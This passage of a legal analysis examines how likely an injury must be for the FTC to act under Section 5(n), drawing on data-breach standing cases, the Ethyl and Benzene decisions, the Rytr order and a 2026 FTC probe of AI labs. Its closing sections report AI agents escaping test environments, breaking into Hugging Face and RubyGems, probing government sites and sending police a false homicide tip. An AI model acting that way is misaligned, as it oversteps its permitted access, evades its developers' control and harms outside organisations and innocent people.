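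The trial judge had dismissed Clemens's suit because nobody had yet stolen her identity. He relied on *Reilly v. Ceridian*, the 2011 case that Wyndham had cited against the FTC. Judge Joseph Greenaway, writing for the appeals court, explained that *Reilly* did not bar all claims based on risk. The unknown hacker in *Reilly* might not have read the data, whereas a known criminal group had deliberately taken Clemens's data and published it. Because the risk of identity theft was substantial, the distress and expense it caused Clemens could count as the separate harm that *TransUnion* requires for damages.

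This rule is consistent with *Clapper*, even though spending money did not help the plaintiffs there, if the court looks at the risk first. Money spent to avoid a danger counts as an injury only if the danger is substantial rather than remote. A plaintiff in Clemens's position can therefore get damages only after showing a risk nearly great enough for an injunction.

But an injunction might help Clemens less than it seems. She also asked the court to make the company improve its security, which would protect any records it still had but would not take the stolen files off the dark web. A plaintiff who wants better security needs to show a danger of another breach, not just of fraud from the last one.

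The Second Circuit's *Bohnak v. Marsh and McLennan Cos* (2023) went further for plaintiffs. A targeted hack of Nancy Bohnak's former employer exposed her name and Social Security number, but she did not allege that anyone had misused them. The court used *TransUnion* to decide whether her injury was concrete and the *McMorris* factors to decide whether it was imminent. Wiggin and Dana's *Second Circuit Ruling Clarifies Threshold Requirements for Data Breach Lawsuits* (2023) reports that she had standing on two grounds, the exposure itself and the time and money she said she had spent protecting herself. On the first, McDonald Hopkins' *Class action data breach lawsuits without tangible harm* quotes the court's statement that she had "been harmed by the exposure of her private information" to a malevolent stranger.

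The most important difference between Bohnak and the PDQ customer is the type of data. A bank can replace a stolen card within days, and a card number alone is usually not enough to open accounts in someone's name, whereas a Social Security number is very hard to change. But courts also differ in how readily they accept risk as an injury, and Bohnak might have lost if she had sued in Florida.

*Booing Bohnak*, a law review article, attacks both of the court's grounds. The first seems vulnerable because it treats the hacker's access as a disclosure of private facts. The old tort of that name usually requires wide publicity, and a thief normally keeps stolen data secret until he can sell it. The court's best defense is Kavanaugh's remark that a modern harm need not be "an exact duplicate" of an old one.

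IAPP's *Third Circuit shows how to establish standing in data breach cases* described the lower courts' response to *TransUnion* as "all over the map". More recently, in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit drew a line much like Kavanaugh's, allowing a damages claim by people who had found their driver's license numbers on the dark web but not by people who hadn't. *TransUnion* had also left open whether a class action may include uninjured people. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Labcorp v. Davis* in 2025, but dismissed the case without answering it.

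### Is being at risk already a harm?

The law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argued in *Risk and Anxiety* (2018) that courts should stop treating data breach victims as uninjured just because no thief has used their data yet. A thief can wait years before using a stolen Social Security number. Meanwhile, the victims worry, watch their accounts and pay for protection, and they are worse off than people whose data is safe. Solove and Citron pointed out that courts already compensate people for risk in other kinds of cases. Some courts let patients recover damages when a doctor's mistake reduces their chance of survival, and some make polluters pay for medical tests for people who were exposed to a toxic substance but are not yet ill.

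The argument that a risk of future loss is itself a present harm has some merit. Suppose a breach gives each of 1,000 people a 1 percent chance of losing $5,000. Most would pay $50 to remove that risk, and an insurer would charge more than $50 to take it on. Something people would pay to be rid of is, in the ordinary sense, already bad for them.

The strongest reply is Kavanaugh's example of the reckless driver. Once it is clear who has been hurt, those people can sue for what they actually lost. Compensating everyone for the risk either charges the company twice or pays the wrong people. In the example, about ten people will lose $5,000 each, for a total of $50,000. If the company pays all 1,000 people $50 now and the ten victims can still sue later, it pays $100,000 for $50,000 of harm. If they can't sue later, 990 people keep $50 despite losing nothing, and the ten get $50 each for a loss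 of $5,000.

The medical examples are only a partial answer. In most lost-chance cases the patient has already died or become worse, and the court uses the lost chance to decide how much of that harm to blame on the doctor. Patients who recovered get no damages. Testing for people exposed to a toxic substance is a better comparison, but there the court compensates a specific expense that the danger makes reasonable. The Third Circuit allowed much the same in *Clemens* without calling the risk itself an injury.

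Still, the reply works better for cars than for data. The woman knows within minutes that she is safe, and if the driver hits her, she knows who did it. A victim of identity theft may not find out for years and, as Edith Ramirez pointed out in LabMD, usually can't trace it to a company. If victims must wait for harm before they sue, then usually nobody pays. Waiting also works only if the victim is alive to sue and the company is able to pay, which is reasonable to assume for credit card fraud but not for a disaster that kills many people.

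These are good reasons to prevent dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, but weaker reasons to pay everyone it endangered. An injunction or an FTC order can prevent the harm without anyone having to put a dollar value on the risk or decide whom to compensate.

### What the FTC can borrow and what it should resist

None of these cases limits the FTC's own proceedings, as its commissioners noted in LabMD. When the agency goes to federal court instead, it enforces a public law on behalf of the government, and courts treat a violation of that law as reason enough for the government to sue, even if the agency itself was not harmed. Kavanaugh's reasoning even helps the FTC. He objected to suits by uninjured private plaintiffs partly because decisions about how aggressively to enforce the law belong to the executive branch, which is accountable to the public.

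But a judge who often hears private data breach suits may well carry assumptions from them into an unfairness case. Wyndham was hoping for this when it cited *Reilly* to Salas. The FTC should have a good answer on the required probability. Alito held that an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of injury is too little for standing, while Congress told the FTC to act when a practice is "likely to cause" injury. A judge who required the FTC to show a "certainly impending" injury would be replacing "likely" with a stricter standard.

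The FTC's data security orders, like injunctions, mostly govern what companies do in future. A judge who wants guidance from *TransUnion* should therefore look to its rule for injunctions, under which an imminent and substantial risk is enough, rather than its rule for damages, which the FTC is not seeking. The injunction rule is fairly close to the "significant risk" standard the FTC wants to use.

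Sand, in *Standing Uncertainty*, would bring the two even closer by reading Alito's "substantial risk" as a matter of expected value, which would make it a sliding scale like the FTC's. But footnote 5 doesn't mention the size of the harm, and the factors the appeals courts use are nearly all about probability. In *Clemens*, for example, Social Security numbers mattered because they make identity theft more likely, not more severe. The standing cases are therefore poor support for acting on a very unlikely harm just because it would be very large.

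*TransUnion* gives the FTC more help on privacy. Kavanaugh listed the "disclosure of private information" among the harms that can be concrete without financial loss. The judges who granted the LabMD stay in 2016 had doubted whether such a harm was substantial, and the FTC could now answer that it is at least concrete enough to support a suit in federal court. The 9,300 patients in the file that Tiversa downloaded resemble the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion sent out. The rest of the 750,000 people in LabMD's records resemble the 6,332 whose reports TransUnion did not send out, because their information was not disclosed either.

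For those people, the FTC would have to rely on a likely future disclosure or argue, as it did in *Kochava*, that the danger was already an injury. Kavanaugh's example of the reckless driver seriously weakens that argument. He was interpreting the Constitution, not Section 5(n), so the example doesn't bind a judge in an unfairness case, but a judge could easily find it persuasive. McKeown's opinions show how much the setting matters. In *Neovi*, where the fraud had already happened, she accepted a significant risk as an injury. When *TransUnion* was before her court, she dissented because the 6,332 had shown no "serious likelihood of disclosure".

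Judges in FTC cases can fairly ask, as courts do in the private suits, how the harm would happen. That means asking who has the data, whether they wanted it, and what they could do with it. The FTC had poor answers for D-Link's routers and better ones in its second complaint against Kochava.

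## Ethyl and the Benzene case: statutes that regulate risk in other words

Other federal agencies also act on harms that have not happened yet, but under statutes with different wording. Courts have had to decide how probable a harm must be under several of these statutes. Their decisions don't bind a judge interpreting Section 5(n), but they show what Congress could have written instead of "likely to cause".

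### Lead in gasoline

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA concluded that lead from car exhausts presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Refiners and additive makers sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

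Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts or that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old lead paint. Lead from all these sources mixes in the blood, so it was very hard to show what harm lead from exhaust alone had done to anyone.

The companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it. Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that the harm must at least be "probable". Wright admitted that dictionaries supported this, but he thought danger combined "probability and severity", so the public could be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as a greater risk of a lesser one.

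He relied on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which a company was dumping waste with asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. The Eighth Circuit held that this endangered health, although the theory that swallowing the fibers causes cancer was "acceptable but unproved". Because the risk was somewhat remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of halting the dumping at once.

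Wright's formula was broader than the case required. The EPA had found a significant risk, which he considered much more certain than the one in *Reserve Mining*. The court therefore held that a significant risk of widespread lead poisoning is a danger even if the poisoning is not probable. Wright left open how far the scale might reach "in an appropriate case", so *Ethyl* is weaker authority for acting on a very remote risk of disaster.

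### The dissent's objection about proof

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, thought the disagreement over the legal standard was mostly semantic and objected mainly to the evidence. The EPA had published three versions of its scientific case. Every other government department that commented on the first two had criticized them, and the third relied on studies that appeared too late for most people to comment on.

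Wilkey wrote that true risk assessment is based on "facts and nothing else". He wanted scientific proof of each step from the gas tank to the bloodstream, and he thought the only convincing evidence of future harm was harm that had already occurred, in ordinary use or in a laboratory. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented separately, agreed that the statute gave the EPA strong precautionary powers, but he required the danger to have "a rational, demonstrable basis in fact".

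Wright replied that certainty may come only after the damage is done. The feared effects would take a lifetime of exposure to appear, and cars had been emitting lead at then-current levels for 20 years at most. He allowed the EPA to draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and suspected connections, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

Wilkey was right that the severity of a harm does not make up for missing evidence about its probability. But if only past harm counted, an agency could do little about a new hazard until it had hurt someone, and the word "endanger" would lose much of its purpose. Wright's answer is better on this point, provided the agency explains how it gets from the available facts to its estimate.

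But the FTC can't claim all the tolerance for uncertainty that Wright allowed the EPA. The EPA was making a general rule, and the court asked only whether the agency's conclusions were rational. In an unfairness case, the FTC has to prove facts about one company, and a federal judge doesn't have to defer to its view of them. Judge Donato's demand for concrete facts in *D-Link* was closer to Wilkey's approach than to Wright's.

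### "Likely to cause" in the Clean Air Act

Section 202 of the 1970 Act also used the words "likely to cause". It covered car emissions that cause or contribute to, or are "likely to cause or to contribute to, air pollution which endangers the public health". Ethyl argued that this provision was more lenient than the one on fuel additives because it covered "likely" dangers.

Wright thought Ethyl had misread the sentence. He read "likely" as describing the link between exhaust and polluted air, and "endangers" as describing the link between polluted air and illness. The EPA could act if exhaust was likely to contribute to the pollution, but the pollution had to be dangerous.

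This helps a company accused by the FTC, because Congress used the two expressions for different purposes in a single sentence. Section 5(n) applies "likely to cause" directly to the injury and does not mention danger. If Congress had worded Section 5(n) like Section 202, the FTC could act against a practice likely to cause a *danger* to consumers, which is close to what the agency wants.

The FTC can answer that both Ethyl and Wright treated "likely" as a lenient word. Wright said it allowed "a somewhat attenuated chain of causation". But he was comparing it with a requirement that exhaust actually contribute to the pollution, and he didn't say how probable the contribution had to be.

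### Benzene and the word "safe"

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. OSHA presumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. Employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce the exposure of some 35,000 workers.

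In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) announced the Supreme Court's decision against OSHA's benzene rule. The statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that the existing limit left workers with a "significant risk" that a lower limit would reduce.

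Three other justices agreed with him about this requirement, and Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote separately, cast the fifth vote against the rule. The Benzene opinion is therefore a plurality opinion, one that fewer than half the justices joined in full. The Court issued it in July 1980, five months before the FTC used the words "significant risk" in note 12 of the Unfairness Statement. The timing suggests a connection, but note 12 does not mention the case.

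Stevens worried that if any risk of cancer were enough, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit, because industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens. He therefore required a minimum level of risk even for a fatal disease. *Ethyl* supports accepting a lower probability when the harm is graver, but the Benzene case supports requiring some minimum probability even then.

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

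Stevens illustrated the limit with two examples. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". If regular inhalation of gasoline vapors containing 2 percent benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant". The second probability is a million times the first, and he didn't say where between them a risk becomes significant. Only three justices joined this part of the opinion.

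Stevens added that OSHA "has no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm" and may make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them. But it has to show that a significant risk is more likely than not to exist, which is a standard for proving the risk and not a measure of its size.

Both of his examples give the odds for each person exposed. The number of deaths to expect also depends on how many people that is:

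expected deaths = number of people exposed × chance of death per person

- For the 35,000 workers who would have benefited from the benzene rule, odds of one in a thousand mean 35 deaths.
- For 795,000 gas station workers, whom the rule left out, the same odds mean 795 deaths.
- If the 35,000 workers each take one drink at odds of one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 0.000035.

The examples also differ in exposure, since one involves a single drink and the other involves regular inhalation. If 200 million people each took five drinks of chlorinated water a day, they would take 365 billion drinks a year, and at one death per billion drinks, about 365 people would die each year. Over seventy years, each person's risk would be about one in 8,000. An agency could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same water depending on whether it used the odds per drink or per lifetime.

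An industry witness had testified that the existing benzene limit would lead to at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one for every 2,000 workers, which is half the rate in Stevens's example of a risk that might well be significant. OSHA lost because it had not made the finding the statute required. Stevens did not rule that the benzene risk was too small, and he expressed no opinion on what the evidence might support.

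### Thirty-five separate deaths or one explosion

If 35,000 workers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, some of them will almost certainly die. The FTC could call that injury "likely" if it is allowed to count the workers as a group, as with the tractors in *Harvester*.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion that would kill all 35,000 workers gives each worker the same odds of dying as the vapors do. If risk is judged by each person's odds, as in Stevens's examples, the two risks are equally significant, but few people would call the explosion likely.

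The choice between "significant risk" and "likely" therefore matters most for a single event that would harm many people at once. Stevens was writing about a workplace chemical and had no reason to consider such an event, so his examples only indirectly support treating the two hazards alike.

### Risks that nobody can quantify

The utility PG&E wanted to store used fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. One of its reasons was that the likelihood of an attack "is not quantifiable".

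Judge Sidney Thomas rejected this for the Ninth Circuit in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). He wrote that the NRC could examine methods of attack, the site's weak points and the possible release of radiation without giving a numerical probability. The agency already did much of this elsewhere, because it had required nuclear plants to plan for a hypothetical attack since 1977. If the risk was "not insignificant", the agency had to take a "hard look" at the consequences.

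Thomas also cited a federal regulation that required agencies to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis had to rest on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture". The regulation addresses improbable disasters much more clearly than Section 5(n) does, though it was written by a White House council, not Congress.

The court did not prohibit the storage site. The NRC prepared a further assessment, and Thomas (2011) rejected a challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), the Third Circuit disagreed with the 2006 ruling in a case about the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the ruling to a Navy site in San Diego and found that the Navy had considered the relevant factors.

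The FTC can use the 2006 ruling against a company that argues a risk can't count unless someone quantifies it. But not knowing a risk's probability isn't evidence that the probability is high, and "not insignificant" is a much lower standard than "likely". A low standard makes sense for a duty to study a risk, because an unnecessary study does much less harm than an unnecessary order to stop doing business.

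### Changes since 2024

*Loper Bright* weakens the part of *Ethyl* in which the court said that the EPA's reading of "will endanger" deserved great deference. But Wright also called that reading "the correct one" and defended it from the text of the Act, so most of his reasoning doesn't depend on deference. *Loper Bright* affects the Benzene case less, because Stevens rejected the agency's reading.

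Two developments in 2025 further weakened *Mothers for Peace*. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what an environmental review should cover. The case concerned a railway, but courts are now more likely to uphold a review that leaves out a terrorist attack. The White House council also withdrew its environmental review regulations, including the one on catastrophic effects.

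### What Congress could have written in 1994

| Statute | Words | How probable the harm must be | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act (1970 text) | "will endanger" | Less probable if the harm is greater | Restricts a fuel additive |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | "safe or healthful employment" | A significant risk | Sets a workplace limit |
| National Environmental Policy Act | "significantly affecting" the environment | In the Ninth Circuit, more than "remote and highly speculative" | Studies the effects |
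| Section 5(n) of the FTC Act | "likely to cause" | Disputed | Orders a company to stop |

A company can argue that Congress knew how to cover improbable dangers and chose a stricter word, "likely", when it wrote Section 5(n) in 1994. In 1977, a year after *Ethyl*, Congress had rewritten the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, and it could have used that phrase again. The company can also point to states that have since defined catastrophic risk in their AI laws. Wright's opinion in *Ethyl* helps the company too, because he held that danger does not require "probable" harm. If "likely" means "probable", then Section 5(n) sets a stricter standard than the one he applied.

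The FTC can reply that courts read protective statutes as covering significant risks even when the statutes don't use those words. The phrase "significant risk" appeared in neither the Clean Air Act provision nor the provision in the Benzene case. Wright set aside the dictionary definition, as Edith Ramirez later did in LabMD, and cited the rule that courts read health legislation generously.

That rule is harder to apply to Section 5(n), which covers hidden fees as well as tractor fires and was written by Congress to restrain the agency. "Safe" and "endanger" are words about risk, and judges had to decide how much risk they allowed, whereas "likely" is already a word about probability. The company's argument is therefore stronger, although the drafters in 1994 may never have thought about the Clean Air Act.

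The FTC has a better argument, which is that it must still weigh costs against benefits after it shows that an injury is likely. In 1981 the Supreme Court held, in a case about cotton dust, that OSHA does not have to do this when it sets a limit for a toxic substance. The requirement of a significant risk is therefore one of the main restraints on OSHA. Because the FTC must always weigh the injury against the benefits of the practice, a low threshold for "likely" would not give it the kind of power that worried Stevens.

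If a court accepted this argument, it would still have to decide which risks are too small to count. Stevens's two examples leave most levels of risk undecided, including the rate in *Harvester*, one serious injury for every 108,000 tractors.

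## Rytr and the 2026 inquiry into AI laboratories

In 2024 the FTC accused the software company Rytr of an unfair practice because customers could use its AI writing tool to produce fake product reviews. The agency had no evidence that anyone had posted one. Fifteen months later it decided the complaint had never shown a likely injury and set aside its settlement with Rytr. In 2026 it began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, some of whose systems had broken into real organizations' computers. Unlike in the Rytr case, the FTC has actual incidents to examine, but it has not said what injury it thinks the companies have caused or are likely to cause.

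### A tool for writing reviews

Rytr offered 43 kinds of AI-written text, from emails to story plots. One was called "Testimonial & Review". A user entered a product name or some keywords, chose a tone and a language, and received up to three draft reviews. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate as many as they liked.

In its complaint of September 25, 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool wrote reviews containing specific details the user had not supplied, and that these reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them. The FTC charged Rytr with one count of deception, on the theory that it gave other people the means to deceive shoppers, and one of unfairness, because the service was allegedly "likely to pollute" the market with fake reviews.

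The FTC's best evidence was the number of drafts. It alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 630 had generated more than 100. Even if the larger groups include the smaller ones, the total is at least:

(24 × 10,000) + (90 × 1,000) + (516 × 100) = 381,600 drafts

A person reviewing their own purchases would not need 10,000 drafts, so it is reasonable to suspect that some of these subscribers were producing fake reviews in bulk.

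Rytr settled, and a majority of the commissioners made the consent order final in December 2024. The order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Consumer Reports (2024) had urged the commissioners to approve it, arguing that the tool would lead to "substantial and foreseeable consumer injury". But foreseeable injury is not necessarily likely, and the two dissenting commissioners thought the FTC had not alleged that injury was likely.

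### Where were the fake reviews?

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that she was "skeptical there is a likelihood of substantial injury". The FTC had made no concrete allegation that any draft was false and had not alleged that anyone had posted one. It assumed that users copied the drafts without checking them, although Rytr gave them several versions to compare. She thought that if injury was likely, the FTC should have been able to give "at least one example" of a false review that had reached consumers.

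Judge Donato had wanted a concrete incident in *D-Link* too, but the demand is fairer here because fake reviews are posted in public, while the owner of a hacked camera may never find out. The FTC quoted several drafts in its complaint, so it could have searched review sites for the same sentences. A search would miss drafts that users had reworded, but someone posting 10,000 reviews is unlikely to reword them all. If the FTC searched and found nothing, that is some evidence that users posted few of the drafts. If it did not search, the lack of examples is weak evidence about Rytr, but the FTC still had no facts to support its claim.

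Holyoak went too far when she wrote, "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm." Taken literally, this would remove "likely to cause" from the statute. She cited the 1980 Unfairness Statement on speculative harm, but not its note 12 on significant risk. Since she also discussed the likelihood of injury, she probably meant that the FTC needs facts, not that someone must always be harmed before it can act. Two months earlier she had supported the FTC's second amended complaint against Kochava, where the FTC could cite real misuse of similar data.

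The FTC could have made a better argument from its own numbers. If users had posted only one draft in 1,000 as a fake review, there would have been about 380 fake reviews. As with the tractors in *Harvester*, some harm can be nearly certain when the rate is low but the total is large. But the FTC would still have needed to show that the injury was substantial. If each of those reviews had led twenty people to waste $10, 7,600 people would have lost a total of $76,000, which could count as a small harm to many people. The FTC did not allege how many drafts users had posted, how many shoppers had relied on them, or how much those shoppers had lost.

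Holyoak's main objection concerned the third part of Section 5(n), the benefits. She thought the tool could help honest customers write reviews they would not otherwise have bothered to write. Even an invented detail could be useful. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might see a sentence about shedding in the draft, remember that their dog had been shedding more, and correct the draft to say so. The FTC had claimed that the tool had little or no legitimate use, which is hard to believe of a program that drafts reviews. But a tool with honest users can still do more harm than good, and neither side had evidence of how many there were.

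### Knowing about the misuse

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson discussed the deception count and joined Holyoak on unfairness. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* mistakenly credits him with Holyoak's unfairness argument.

Ferguson argued that selling a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses violates Section 5 only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it unlawfully. Without that rule, he wrote, the FTC could sue the makers of pencils and printers. He compared Rytr's tool to Sony's Betamax video recorder. In 1984, the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell the recorder because it had substantial lawful uses, even though some owners used it to infringe copyright.

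Section 5(n) does not mention knowledge, so this argument does not apply directly to unfairness. The test in *Neovi*, whether the injury was a predictable consequence of what the company did, is looser than Ferguson's. But the company in *Neovi* would have been liable under either test, because it knew that many of its customers were committing fraud. The FTC did not allege that Rytr knew of any fake reviews.

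The two tests would differ for a tool that nobody has yet misused. The seller might have no reason to suspect any particular customer but still be able to predict that one among millions will eventually cause terrible harm. Under Ferguson's rule for deception, the seller would probably not be liable. Under *Neovi*, it might be responsible for the harm, but the FTC would still have to show that the harm was likely.

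### Why the FTC changed its mind

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". By December Ferguson was the chairman, and he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted 2-0 to set aside the Rytr order. The company consented.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that the agency had not alleged enough to show that Rytr's tool "causes or is likely to cause any injury to consumers", let alone a substantial one. The order also found no facts to support the claim that the harm outweighed the benefits.

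Their policy reason was that the settlement "unduly burdens innovation in the nascent AI industry". They based this on the legal reason, reasoning that because Rytr had not broken the law, the ban gave consumers no benefit that could justify the burden. They did not write that an AI company is allowed to cause a likely injury because its industry is new.

Ferguson's 2024 dissent comes closer to that view. He wrote that "doomsayers" warned AI might threaten human civilization, that neither they nor AI's enthusiasts really understood its potential, and that this ignorance was "a reason to stay our hand". His argument is about when the FTC should use its power, and it does not help interpret "likely". It is also weaker for large, permanent harms. If the FTC waits too long to act on fake reviews, it can still stop them later, but waiting could be a much worse mistake with these harms.

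The 2025 decision has limited legal weight. Nobody argued for keeping the order, because Rytr wanted to be free of it, and no court reviewed the decision. The commissioners did not define "likely" or mention LabMD, so they did not withdraw Edith Ramirez's view that a significant risk is enough. A complaint without facts about the size of a risk would fail under both her test and Chappell's.

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness authority. This is a reasonable prediction about the current commissioners. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the FTC's announcement that the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm". But the legal reasoning in the decision is narrower, because the commissioners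 faulted the FTC for showing neither an injury nor a *likely* injury. Good evidence of a likely injury could still be enough.

Rytr therefore helps a company that sells a tool people could misuse if the FTC has no evidence that anyone has misused it or is likely to. It helps a company less if the company's own tests show that customers can easily get dangerous assistance, or if competitors' customers have already used a similar tool to hurt people. The FTC had neither kind of evidence against Rytr.

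The White House issued another executive order on AI on December 11, 2025, and the law firm Alston & Bird discussed it together with the Rytr decision. The order called for an FTC policy statement on how the FTC Act applies to AI. Companies could learn from such a statement which cases the agency plans to bring, but it would not bind a court on the meaning of "likely".

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

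On September 30, 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories over potential dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The official said the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives. The plans also covered METR, a research group that tests AI models.

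The FTC's legal theory is known only in outline. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency was looking into "unfair or deceptive acts" and potential harm to consumers. That description covers nearly everything the FTC can do under Section 5, so it does not show whether the agency is preparing an argument about likely injury.

Reports differ on when the investigation began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began in the summer. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that Ferguson began it before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Reuters reported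 only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies before the break-in, which made the matter more urgent. If NDTV Profit is right, the FTC started for some other reason, which it has not explained.

The FTC then went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported on October 15 in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* summarizes an unnamed source's account of the details. According to the source, the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and content about the companies' privacy policies. It also planned to question both companies' top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

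The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering deception. If a company falsely promised that it tested its models safely, the FTC could sue over the promise, as it did with D-Link, without proving a likely injury. The investigation could therefore lead to a case, and even an order about safety practices, without any ruling on what "likely to cause" means.

A subpoena also lets the FTC look for the kind of facts it lacked against D-Link and Rytr. The laboratories may have internal estimates of how often their agents do something unauthorized and of what a safeguard would cost. The investigation differs from the study of chatbots and children that the FTC began in September 2025 under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. That study also included OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

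A subpoena is not an accusation, however. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* at the start of October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action it might take. By mid-October, the FTC still had not publicly identified a practice it considered unfair or a group of consumers it thought the companies had injured.

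### Ferguson on responsibility for agents

At an event in Austin on September 25, Ferguson had objected to describing agents as if they had "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thought the developers who instruct agents should be liable for the harm agents cause. He also suggested that the FTC could apply to AI developers the authority it has over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

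Ferguson's position in Rytr was different but not necessarily inconsistent. The danger in Rytr was that customers might misuse a product, and nobody had shown that they did. In the 2026 incidents, the developers were running the agents themselves, and the agents had already broken into real systems. Because no customer was involved, Ferguson's requirement that a company know about its customers' misuse has little relevance to those incidents.

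A claim about failing to disclose a breach would also be relatively easy to fit into Section 5(n), because people can't protect themselves if nobody tells them their data has been taken. But such a claim would cover only the harm that follows a breach and would not require a laboratory to prevent future breaches.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it brought the Rytr case, argued more broadly in September 2026 that law enforcers can already charge companies for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products" (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*). She is right that there is no exemption for AI. But an unvetted product may still be safe, so under Section 5(n) the FTC would have to connect the lack of testing to an actual or likely injury.

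### Who was affected by the break-ins

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face during testing by OpenAI. Keith reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the most serious example of unexpected behavior the company had seen. Common Dreams reports that OpenAI's models had also broken into RubyGems, an online service for programmers, some months earlier. CBS News reports that Anthropic has also disclosed cyberattacks by agents that escaped their testing environments.

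Other incidents involved governments. OpenAI said in September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Engadget describes these sites as hacked, but according to Keith, OpenAI said the models had accessed only public information and had not compromised any system, so whether this was an intrusion is in dispute. Engadget also reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to access government sites and that one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

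These accounts give no figure for the losses and identify no consumer who lost money, which would matter in a lawsuit. In *Wyndham* the FTC could point to fraud against hotel guests, whereas the known victims here are mainly organizations. The FTC could answer that a business can be a consumer, as the fuel card customers in *Corpay* were. But those businesses had bought something from Corpay, while Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Even if "consumers" need not be customers, a court might hesitate to call a hacked business a consumer just because it was harmed.

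The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the agents had exposed the personal data of people who use these services, or that people had spent money protecting themselves. Investigating and repairing a break-in also costs money, even if nobody steals anything, and the FTC could ask Hugging Face how much it spent. The false homicide tip suggests another kind of injury, because police who believe such a tip could question or arrest an innocent person.

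### What the break-ins show about future harm

The break-ins remove one defense that D-Link and Rytr had. A laboratory can no longer argue that an agent only "could" escape from a test and attack an outsider, because the FTC can point to a date, a target and the company's own account.

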